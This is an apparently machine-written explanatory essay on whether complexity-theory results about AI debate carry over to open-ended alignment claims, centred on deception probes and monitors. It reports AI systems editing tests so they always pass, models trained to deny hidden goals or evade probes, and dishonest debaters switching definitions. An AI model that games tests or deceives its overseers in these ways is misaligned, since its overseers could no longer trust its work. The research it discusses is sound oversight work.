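# How far complexity-theory results about AI debate apply to open-ended research claims

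## What does comparing debate to a complexity class prove?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems play a zero-sum game in which they argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, usually a person, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and included a theorem about it. The theorem shows that, under stated assumptions, a judge with modest computing power can reach correct answers to problems far harder than the judge could solve alone. It comes from computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them.

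The wish for a weak judge comes from how developers train AI systems. For some tasks, people can show the system what to do, for instance by labelling pictures. People cannot perform other tasks, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can still grade them. On harder tasks, people can no longer tell a good result from a bad one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many choices with several plausible options, as well as rules missing from the task description, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished work very hard to grade. AI systems can learn to exploit poor grading. In slightly misconfigured training environments for software engineering, they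 often learn to edit the tests so that they always pass, and some of those systems went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding.

Many approaches to training safe AI rely on people or weaker AI systems to supervise more capable ones. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is using complexity theory to try to establish when such arrangements have desirable equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can get.

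### The debate game

In the 2018 version of the game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, following instructions in ordinary language such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Irving and his co-authors illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, and the judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. It doesn't stop when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about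 Bali before anyone mentioned passports.

The exchange leaves out almost everything relevant to the choice, such as the quality of the beaches or the weather in February. All the possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path through it. A game of Go has the same structure. The best opening move depends on a tree of possible continuations, yet a novice can watch two strong players finish one game, count the score and learn something about who played better. The single path is informative because each player had an incentive to steer it towards the other's weakest point.

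The case for debate then depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether the claim holds in any particular setting as an empirical question. The theorem describes an idealised setting in which it does hold.

### From P to PSPACE, one speaker at a time

To prove a theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H, which reads a statement and outputs true or false. H must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input of n symbols. This is the usual way to model a judge with limited computing power. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

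Suppose first that nobody speaks. The judge looks at the question q and computes H(q). The yes-or-no problems a judge can settle this way make up the class P.

Alice can now offer a piece of evidence x before the judge decides. The answer is yes if there is an x such that H(q, x) = 1, and the problems of this form make up the class NP. A standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether many yes-or-no variables can be set so that every logical condition in a long list holds. Finding suitable values may take a very long search, but once Alice has written them down, the judge only has to check each condition.

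Evidence can have a hidden flaw, so Bob may reply with a statement y. The answer to q is now yes if there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1. In the holiday question, Alice names a destination x, here Alaska, Bob names a rival y, and the judge compares the two. The judge could never check every destination on Earth, but if Bob knows them all and cannot name a better one than Alaska, no better one exists.

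Each further turn adds a "there is" or "for all" to the formula and moves the problem up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas can express any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the input's length, however long that takes.

| Who speaks before the judge decides | When the answer is yes | Class |
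|---|---|---|
| Nobody | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Alice | there is x with H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | there is x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P, the second level of the hierarchy |
| n alternating turns, n fixed | there is x₀ such that for all x₁ … H(q, x₀, x₁, …) = 1 | ΣₙP, the n-th level |
| Alternating turns, their number polynomial in the length of q | the same formula, with more turns for longer questions | PSPACE |

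PSPACE contains some very hard problems, such as playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, or simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps when the description of its state stays small throughout. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but complexity theorists almost universally expect it to be, and the theorem's interest depends on that expectation.

### The theorem and its proof

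Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper shows that for any problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps solves L. Optimal play means that each debater always makes the best possible move, however much computation that takes.

The proof starts from the textbook result that every problem L in PSPACE has a polynomial-time H and a polynomial number of turns such that the answer to q is yes exactly when the alternating formula in the last row of the table is true. The formula can then be read as a game in which each "there is" is a move by Alice and each "for all" is a move by Bob. If the formula is true, Alice has a first move after which, whatever Bob does, she has another good move, and so on until H outputs 1. If it is false, Bob has a reply to every opening by Alice that lets him force H to output 0. So when both play optimally,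 Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

The guarantee for an honest debater who defends a true claim is called completeness, and the guarantee that a dishonest debater cannot gain by defending a false one is called soundness. Both follow directly from the formula. The converse also holds, because a computer can determine who wins any debate of polynomial length by trying lines of play one at a time and reusing the same memory. Debate with a polynomial-time judge therefore decides exactly the problems in PSPACE, which the 2018 paper writes as DEBATE = PSPACE.

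The method needs two debaters because the main results for a single prover do not carry over to questions that depend on human judgement. A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that one powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the proof works on the exact mathematical definition of the problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main results of this kind become false once the computation may consult a black box, a device that returns answers without showing how it reached them. Human judgement is such a black box to an AI developer. Competition between two debaters avoids this problem because the quantifiers still match the turns, whatever H consults.

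### Counting primes by debate

Irving and colleagues use counting primes as their example. In a small version, Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge has no time to count them but can add two numbers and test whether a given number is prime. Alice must split the disputed range in half and state how many primes each half contains. Bob then picks the half whose count he says is false, and the debate continues on that half alone.

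| Range in dispute | Alice's total | Alice's subtotals | True subtotals | Bob points to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 3 in 76–88, 2 in 89–100 | 2 and 2 | 76–88 |
| 76–88 | 3 | 1 in 76–82, 2 in 83–88 | 1 and 1 | 83–88 |
| 83–88 | 2 | 1 in 83–85, 1 in 86–88 | 1 and 0 | 86–88 |
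| 86–88 | 1 | 1 in 86–87, 0 in 88 | 0 and 0 | 86–87 |
| 86–87 | 1 | 0 for 86, 1 for 87 | 0 and 0 | 87 |

After seven halvings, the dispute has narrowed from a hundred numbers to one, and Alice is committed to the claim that 87 is prime. The judge divides 87 by 3, gets 29, and awards the debate to Bob.

Alice could have put her extra prime somewhere else, or spread the error by claiming 14 primes in the lower half and 12 in the upper, but she would still have lost. Two correct subtotals add up to the correct total, so at every level a false total requires at least one false subtotal, unless Alice's figures visibly fail to add up. Splitting the count this way is a decomposition in the strict sense, meaning that the answers to the subclaims together determine the answer to the original claim. If Alice had truthfully said 25, she could have given true subtotals at every level, and Bob would have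 had no winning reply.

When Alice wins a debate, the judge has done a few additions and tested one number, and has learned nothing directly about the other 99. Alice's win supports her total only if Bob would have found a false subtotal had there been one. The transcript is therefore much weaker evidence than a proof, which convinces a reader no matter who wrote it.

In this example Bob could find the false half because anybody can count the primes up to 100. For numbers of up to n bits there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the debate needs only about n halvings. With 1,000-bit numbers that means roughly a thousand short rounds, which a patient judge could realistically follow. But the theorem also assumes that the debaters can count the primes in such a large range, which is unrealistic. The best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes on the order of 2 to the power n/2 steps, or about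 2⁵⁰⁰ here, and no physical computer could carry them out.

The same halving settles disputes about a simulation. Alice states where the simulation ends and where it stood halfway, Bob names the half he disputes, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. The same idea underlies the textbook result in the proof of Theorem 1. A computation with polynomial memory can pass through at most exponentially many states before it repeats itself, and polynomially many halvings cut exponentially many steps down to one. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when each step includes some randomness, because a dishonest Alice can pick the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible while the end result is extremely improbable. They left open how to design a natural debate for such cases. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate later supplied protocols for stochastic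 systems, under further assumptions.

### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A transcript of polynomial length can still be much longer than any person would read. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how little of it the judge needs to see. They define the debate query complexity of a problem as the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript together, that a judge must inspect to decide every case correctly. Their main theorem shows that the problems for which this number grows only in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the input in bits, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a helper string of polynomial length that depends only on the length of the input. If an efficient debate can settle a problem at all, it can do so with the judge reading only on the order of log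 n bits.

The proof uses a technique called cross-examination. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, the judge's procedure for reaching a verdict can be written as a circuit of m simple gates, each with two inputs. After the ordinary debate, Alice writes down the value of every gate. If the verdict she reports is wrong, the value of some gate does not follow from its inputs, and Bob points to such a gate. The judge then checks only that gate instead of running the whole procedure. This requires reading log m + 3 bits. Bob's pointer takes log m bits (base 2) because there are m gates to choose from, and the other three bits are the value Alice gave for the gate and the values of its two inputs.

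No protocol could do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can read fewer than 2^ℓ different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all n input bits, 2^ℓ must exceed n, so ℓ must exceed log n. Letting the judge choose positions at random and err up to a third of the time lowers this bound by at most three bits.

For an input of a million bits, the 2026 paper estimates that the judge reads about 20 bits, however hard the problem is. That figure is log n without its constant factor. If the judge's circuit has n² gates, the formula gives about 43 bits. Both numbers are tiny, and the result answers one worry, that human time alone would make debate impractical in principle.

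The saving depends on a requirement that matters more for human judges than the constant does. Cross-examination needs a circuit for the judge's verdict that all parties know in advance, so that "gate 70,412 is wrong" has a definite meaning. Nobody has such a circuit for a person weighing an argument. The paper's open problems include judges whose workings are opaque and judges who consult human values. The paper also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and leaves open whether logarithmic reading still works when their computing power is limited and whether debates between real language models show it.

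### Choosing the judge

Theorem 1 starts from a problem and then lets the designer choose a judge to suit it. For primes, the judge H adds up subtotals and tests one number. For Go, it checks the rules and counts the score. In both cases, someone who already understood the problem's structure wrote H so that the debater who was right would win. In practice, the judge comes first, because a developer has certain people available, with their habits of reasoning, and brings them one question after another.

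Optimal play before a fixed judge shows whether Alice has a winning strategy before that judge. Whether this also answers the question someone wanted to ask depends entirely on how the judge decides. For example, if the judge always sides with the more confident speaker, the debate is still a zero-sum game, but optimal play doesn't show whether a number is prime.

One could reply that people follow instructions, so choosing a judge just means choosing the instructions. Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, builds this idea into a definition. A training method reaches a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the human has some strategy under which an optimal model gives the right answer. Hubinger adds that the human need not be able to verify the answer, and would trust it because they know the model is optimal. This reply is good for primes, where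 the instructions are short. It is weaker for questions where nobody has managed to write down what would make an answer right. Irving and colleagues were hopeful. They took the theorem to indicate that, above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, but they left open whether people are above that threshold.

Later theory instead gives the debaters and the judge access to a human-judgement oracle, a device that returns a human's answer to a question. The model treats that answer as correct by definition. According to Li and colleagues, all theoretical work on debate before theirs models human judgement as a black box of this sort. Theorists can then avoid describing how people judge, but only by assuming that people judge correctly.

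Theorem 1 guarantees that a winning strategy exists, but a training process still has to find it. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a learning problem in which the debaters start out not knowing the judge's rule. For each question in a series, they propose an answer, argue, and receive only the judge's verdict. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which debaters who work against each other never learn the true answers, while debaters who cooperate to get information out of the judge learn them after a constant number of mistakes.

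The paper also considers a judge who sometimes errs. For any constant d above 1, it constructs a problem on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but on the order of d times k mistakes if the judge gets k rounds wrong. In ordinary online learning, where the labels are correct except in k corrupted rounds, the learner makes about k mistakes plus a term that grows more slowly. These constructed worst cases don't show that a typical debate is so fragile, but they do show that a judge who is right nearly all the time is not a safe substitute for the error-free judge of Theorem 1.

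### An analogy, by its authors' own account

Irving and colleagues write that the complexity arguments "are analogies only", and that they do not expect tractable machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. Their conclusion repeats that the model assumes limited but error-free judges and agents with unlimited computing power. They take the theorem to show that, at least in theory, the ability of the people giving feedback need not limit what a well-behaved AI system can do. The limits would then be the capacity of the models and the developers' ability to train them. This result matters because one might otherwise have thought that a judge can only supervise work that the judge can check.

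Readers have argued about how literally to take the comparison. One commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that if people can solve every problem in P, and nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, then no machine can solve a problem that people cannot. The commenter blamed the assumption that people can solve everything in P, noting that they cannot multiply a trillion numbers together, although that task is in P, but can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten conditions, although the general problem is NP-complete. A complexity class describes how difficulty grows with problem size, not which problems a person can solve with a fixed amount of time and attention. Hubinger replied that the proofs are best treated as something like analogies that help in understanding how powerful different proposals are in theory, and accepted that real models need guarantees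 that hold away from the optimum.

Complexity theory describes problems with an endless series of ever larger inputs, and a single question has no such series. A program that ignores its input and prints a stored proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, but this doesn't help anyone who lacks the proof. Similarly, any single yes-or-no question with a definite answer is trivially in P, because either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" solves it, but complexity theory doesn't determine which. We therefore can't conclude anything about a single research claim from the fact that debate reaches PSPACE alone. The way opponents in a debate narrow a large disagreement down to a small one that the judge can check might still carry over.

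Lechner and colleagues also question whether computing power is the right thing to compare. They consider it unlikely that any physical computer will solve worst-case NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and expect an AI system's advantage over people to come mostly from facts it has learned about the world. If they are right, the theorem addresses a difference in computing power, but the difference in knowledge matters more.

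"AI safety via debate" (2018) itself contains the warning most relevant to research claims, in a section on whether honesty is actually the best policy. Many judgements require someone to combine several lines of evidence, whereas a debate follows only one. Alice can summarise the evidence and let Bob challenge any part of her summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, as the subtotals of primes do, but Irving and colleagues did not know whether it works in general. Sophisticated arguments may also depend on concepts that the judge does not understand and that nobody can reduce to mechanical rules, or on ways of reasoning that people have yet to learn. Irving and colleagues concede that their result may not hold up when AI systems need "powerful but informal reasoning", or when people cannot formalise their criteria for judgement. They hoped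 to learn more from debates between human experts.

### Six premises

Suppose the disputed claim is that an alignment agenda, a research programme for making AI systems do what their developers intend, will keep working as the systems become more capable. The reasoning behind Theorem 1 applies only if six premises hold.

1. The question has a definite answer. In the theorem every question q has the answer yes or the answer no, before anyone starts to argue.
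2. The judge applies the right criterion. Irving, in a later post on systematic human error, describes the usual form of this assumption: there is a procedure, too expensive to run in full, that consults human judgement and would give a safe answer if somebody did run it.
3. The judge can check the leaf statements, the ones at which a debate stops. "87 is prime" is a leaf statement that anyone can check with a little arithmetic.
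4. A false claim always has a false part. A wrong total forces a wrong subtotal, and without this Bob would have nothing to point to.
5. The debaters play optimally. Bob has to find the false part as well as know that there is one, which fails for an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither debater can feasibly locate.
6. Nobody can fake the evidence that the debaters reveal, and the debaters can actually produce it. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss: two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether it came up heads if the judge never gets to see the coin.

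## Is "this alignment agenda will scale" a claim the theorem could apply to?

The six premises are easier to test on a claim about one agenda: "Probes that read a model's internal activations to detect deception will keep working as models become more capable." A probe is a small classifier that developers train to predict something about a model, such as whether it is lying, from its activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. As worded, the claim fails the first premise, that the question has a definite answer before anyone argues about it. More careful wording can fix much of this, but some of the reworded claims then fail the sixth premise because they depend on evidence the debaters cannot produce.

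### Hard but definite

A formal problem needs a fixed input and a fixed rule that determines whether the answer is yes or no. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) states this requirement for a setting in which a person questions one AI system instead of judging two. Its model covers only statements that are definitely true or definitely false. Its running example is the claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts, which can be settled by a finite list of time comparisons. The claim that the schedule is good would fall outside the model. The claim must also stay the same throughout the review, and anyone who revises it must start a new review.

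A definite claim can still be extremely hard to settle. A polyhedron is a solid with flat faces, in any number of dimensions, and any two of its corners are connected by a path along its edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that the number of edges needed never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and the number of dimensions. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that researchers in the field disagreed about it, and most would not have bet either way. Kalai (2026) recalls in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that he ran an open online collaboration in 2010 to prove or disprove it. In November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof that passed Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Huiberts believed the result because of the Lean certificate, without looking at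 the proof.

Experts disagreed about the conjecture, but it was never vague, because its definitions fixed the answer before anyone knew it. Settling it also required no evidence from outside those definitions. This mattered because no one could ever exhibit a counterexample as large as the smallest one in the construction, which has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions according to an AI system's estimate that Huiberts reports.

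### What the claim about probes leaves open

Researchers define "deception" differently, and their definitions disagree on some cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, look for knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model itself believes to be false, regardless of its intent. A true but misleading statement can meet the first definition but not the second. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if someone instructed the model to deceive and it got a statement wrong that it otherwise answers correctly. This definition excludes lies that a model tells without being instructed to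 deceive.

The phrase "keep working" is just as open. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts from their FIBS dataset, then tested them in SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an AI agent does an ordinary job and, in some runs, also follows instructions to carry out a hidden side task. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, only one percentage point ahead of the strongest text monitor, a language model that reads what the agent does. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad step higher than a randomly chosen innocent one.

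Using a probe as an alarm also requires a cut-off score. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more bad steps than a text monitor did. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose each cut-off using the same innocent steps they tested it on, which a developer watching a new system could not do. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studied probes for harmful requests rather than deception, suggests that this could matter a lot. A probe trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on two of that model's successors, but a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, so whether such a probe "keeps working" depends on whether one looks at its AUROC or its cut-off.

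The claim also doesn't specify whether "probes" means today's designs or future ones as well. According to Hollinsworth and colleagues, *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found probes ineffective on models that deny having a hidden goal. A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues' own probes reached AUROCs between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of eight such models. The claim gives no date or budget, although a large part of the case for probes is that they need few resources. Nor does it describe the adversary, which could be an agent that has merely been instructed to pursue a side task or one that has learned to fool the probe.

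Three explicit versions fill in these blanks in different ways:

| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | In the SHADE-Arena scenarios, probes trained on all of FIBS have a higher AUROC on the largest Qwen3.5 model tested than on the smallest. |
| Deadline | On the most capable open-weight model available on 31 December 2028, by a leaderboard named in advance, a probe built by the published FIBS method will catch at least 90% of side-task steps in SHADE-Arena and flag at most 1% of innocent steps. Its cut-off will come from separate data, and it will cost less than a hundredth as much to run as the model. |
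| Adversary | A probe built by that method will catch at least 90% of strategically deceptive statements, and flag at most 1% of honest ones, from any model that surpasses human experts at AI research, including a model trained to evade the probe. |

The answer to the benchmark version is yes, because every probe Hollinsworth and colleagues tested scored far lower on the smallest model of each family. The other two versions are open and could easily have different answers, since a probe might pass the 2028 test and still fail against a model that had learned to evade it.

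The benchmark version fits the theorem's pattern well. A fixed calculation gives the answer from the recorded steps, their labels and the probe's scores. If there were too many steps for the judge to count, Alice and Bob could repeatedly halve the disputed total, as they did with the primes. But anyone with the data can run the calculation themselves, so debate adds very little.

### Switching definitions mid-debate

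Suppose Alice argues that probes keep working on more capable models, and that if they keep working, developers can rely on them to catch a deceptive model. If Bob attacks the first step, Alice says "working" means a high AUROC and cites the results. If he attacks the second, she says "working" means catching nearly all deception with few false alarms, which would justify relying on probes. Alice can defend each step separately, but she can't defend both using the same meaning of "working".

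In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe running into this tactic in late 2019, when they had people at OpenAI debate tricky physics puzzles. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement does increase if "the iceberg" means only the ice that remains, but not if it means the ice and the trapped air together. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which step came under attack. The judge couldn't simply penalise vagueness, because each argument was limited to 250 characters and the honest debater inevitably said ambiguous things too.

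Their remedy is cross-examination, which differs from the gate-checking technique of the same name. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before it knew which step would be attacked. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with primes. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and supports this with the claim that two of them lie "between 5 and 10". The honest debater asks a copy whether that range includes 5. If it does, the two primes are 5 and 7, but the range overlaps with the one below it, so the subtotals no longer support the total. If it doesn't, only 7 is left and the subtotal is false. In the formal model, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, where yes answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and can be checked in exponential time.

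Bob could use the same device to ask an early copy of Alice what she means by "working", then attack whichever step her answer undermines. Barnes and colleagues thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the method. They hoped a debater who refused to commit to a claim would at least be unable to build on it later.

For research claims, a consistent Alice is the bigger problem. She can define "working" as a high AUROC in SHADE-Arena, keep to that definition in every answer, and deservedly win a debate about the benchmark version. Cross-examination forces her to choose a meaning, but it doesn't show that she chose the one the questioner meant. Barnes and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by looking for puzzles that clearly had one right answer to anyone who understood them. Even then, several promising puzzles turned out to be underspecified, with a reasonable case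 for a different answer. Careful wording can remove most ambiguity, but someone has to do it before the debate starts, and for an open-ended claim that means deciding what the question should have been.

### Facts that nobody can reveal yet

The deadline version has little ambiguity left, but no debate held in 2026 can settle it. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge small pieces of evidence that nobody can fake, such as one region of an enormous image. The judge can't see the test results of a 2028 model, just as the judge never sees the coin in their example. But the debaters haven't seen these results either, so they have nothing to reveal. Unlimited computing power wouldn't help unless the question came with a description of the world detailed enough to simulate the next two years.

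The debaters could instead argue about a forecast, such as how likely a pass in 2028 is, given today's evidence. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also warn that debate becomes useless if the best move is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. For the deadline version of the claim, "nobody knows yet" may well be the right answer, and a debate that reached it would have worked as intended, though a funder would still not know whether the probes will pass.

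Much of the evidence for such a forecast is also the kind Barnes and colleagues tried to avoid. They had trouble with a question about slinkies, because videos showed exactly what a slinky does but none of the debaters or experimenters could easily explain why. They write that they don't expect or require debate to work when a debater can offer only observations and no explanation. The improvement of probes with model size is largely this kind of observation. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured it across nine models but have no theory that predicts where it will stop.

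Somebody can test the deadline version when the date comes. Waiting is much more dangerous for the adversary version. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that nobody can safely put a very advanced system in a position to cause serious harm and then observe whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, including probe results, and judge how much these imply about the system. The adversary version falls outside Zhang and colleagues' guarantees on two grounds, because they exclude tasks whose evidence is unavailable and tasks that concern how a program behaves on every input.

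### Would it scale if someone funded it?

A funder may hear that probes "would scale if funded". If the money never comes, nobody will ever be able to look up the answer. Stating the exact sum and the number of years makes the claim clearer but doesn't change this. A conditional prediction is better because people can check it if the funder pays, though it stays unsettled otherwise.

Counterfactual claims about a single AI model are more tractable, because researchers can rerun a model under changed conditions but not a research field. Smith and colleagues argue that any judgement that a behaviour is strategic deception rests on counterfactual claims. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe, falsely, that it needs the toilet, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. To tell which, one has to see what the dog does when the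 owner is clearly sceptical.

Hollinsworth and colleagues do something similar with AI models. They ask a model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the model gives the same answer every time. Then they add a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches, they label the new answer a knowing falsehood. But Smith and colleagues show that a prompt can sometimes change what a model believes instead of making it lie, in which case the label would be wrong.

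One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' results shows how much depends on such labels. They tested a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Their probe barely separated the model's supposed lies from honest denials, with an AUROC of 63%. After further tests, including some with a second tool that interprets activations, they concluded that the probe was probably right and that the model did not necessarily believe it had the goal in that context. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the context, the AUROC rose to 93%. Their reading is plausible, but if researchers may correct the labels whenever they conflict with a probe's output, no fixed rule determines whether the probe has failed. A debate about whether probes detect deception would need such a rule before it began.

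### "Adequately"

Evaluative words such as "adequately" and "robustly" can be replaced with numbers, as in the deadline version, but choosing the numbers still requires judgment. If a company's agents take a million innocent steps a day, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms a day. Whether that rate is adequate depends on how many alarms the staff can review and how much harm a missed case would do. Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the rate is adequate. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy when it lacks clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. One of their examples is working out what a research paper implies.

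A debate about the deadline version would never examine whether 90% and 1% were sensible thresholds, although that may be what a developer most needs to know. Similarly, the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture settled a mathematical question but not whether the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving optimisation problems, is fast in practice. The conjecture mattered partly because the textbook simplex method moves from corner to corner of a polyhedron, but Huiberts considers the disproof's practical relevance limited because real software uses many tricks that the textbook account leaves out. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that checking a formal version of a claim does not show that the formal version faithfully represents the original.

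### Asking which answer is better

A judge can also decide a debate without ruling on whether a claim is true. Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues used, one debater makes a claim, the other adds an objection, and the judge decides whether the claim with the objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. In the holiday debate, the judge only had to rank Alaska against Bali, since a destination is neither true nor false.

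If a judge compares two answers about probes, the prediction that probes will keep working would probably lose to the same prediction with an objection added, such as that false alarms may make probes hard to use in practice. The judge could prefer the second answer without deciding whether probes will keep working. Comparing answers this way handles vague and evaluative wording well, because debaters can attack an answer for being vague. But the judge still can't tell which of two forecasts is more accurate before the result is in.

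Judging this way weakens the theorem's guarantee. Optimal play now finds an answer that the judge ranks below no rival, and such an answer may not exist. Suppose a judge compares three safety methods in pairs on cost, accuracy and robustness, and always prefers the method that is better on two of those criteria. The judge may then prefer the first method to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, so whoever answers last can always win. Some answers may also not be comparable. Irving and colleagues imagine Alice arguing that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to rank. Bob then has to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets.

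A ranking also doesn't show that the winner is good enough. If every answer is overconfident, the least overconfident one still wins. Hollinsworth and colleagues have good evidence that probes catch more than text monitors at the same false-alarm rate, but a developer who wants to release a model because a probe found nothing needs to know whether the probe catches enough.

The largest concession is that a verdict may no longer be right or wrong independently of the judge. A judge who ruled that 87 is prime would be mistaken, whatever anyone thought of the debate. Whether an answer is "more accurate" still depends partly on the facts, but whether it is "more helpful" depends on what the judge cares about, so two careful judges can rank the same pair of answers differently without either being wrong. In that case, completeness and soundness guarantee only that the debate's outcome matches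 the judge's ranking.

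## Can a human judge check the statements on which such a debate ends?

Suppose Alice and Bob treat the deadline version of the claim about probes as a forecast and debate it. Alice says that, given today's evidence, a probe built by the published method will probably pass the 2028 test, and she cites experiments on current models. Bob accepts the measurements but doubts that they carry over to the 2028 model, which may be far larger. Alice's case then depends on the statement "this experiment on a small model is relevant to a much larger one", and the judge has to decide whether it is true.

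The judge can check many facts about the experiment, such as how many transcripts it used and whether Alice reported the AUROC correctly, but these don't settle whether the experiment is relevant. Alice could break relevance into parts: the two models share an architecture, had similar training, and deceive people in similar ways. Even if the judge confirms all of this, Bob can reply that some other difference matters more, such as the larger model's ability to notice that it is being tested. Alice then has to argue that the similarities outweigh that difference, which is another judgement about relevance. The prime-counting debate always ends with a test of a single number, but an argument about relevance may not end in a test at all.

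In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) encounters the same difficulty when asking which safety research people can hand over to AI systems. The post's best candidates are "number-go-up tasks", whose output is a number that anyone can verify. It also gives examples of problems that are hard to put in this form, including whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

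### When the parts stay fuzzy

Bowkis and colleagues discuss almost the same statement. In their example, researchers estimate the probability that a new AI agent is not scheming, meaning that it does not pursue a hidden objective. One subtask is to decide how relevant an experiment is if it was run on a "model organism", a model deliberately built to show a particular fault. A person has to make that decision, and a mistake could invalidate every safety assessment that cites the experiment. Existing oversight proposals, including debate, assume that a single person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect some subtasks to remain so difficult that experts disagree about them.

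A debate can end on a fuzzy statement if people judge that kind of statement reliably. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture contains a bus, even though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. The danger comes from statements that people systematically misjudge. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, despite a lack of evidence, that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give up the idea. If a debate in 1880 had ended on a statement about the aether, a panel of leading physicists would probably have judged it wrongly, and with little disagreement.

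Bowkis and colleagues nevertheless think decomposition is useful as long as people find each subtask easier to judge correctly than the main task. They consider how far this holds in alignment research an open question. It plausibly holds for the probes, since someone assessing one experiment has much less to keep in mind than someone assessing a whole agenda. Combining many correlated judgements afterwards is a separate problem.

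However, a debate ends on one leaf statement, and the debaters' moves determine which, so the subtasks need to be easier where debates actually end. A judge who finds most of the leaves easy could still face a hard one every time, because the hard ones are where a dishonest debater has a chance of winning. Training may make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers train AI systems to win human approval, the errors that remain are mostly those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

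### Correct by definition

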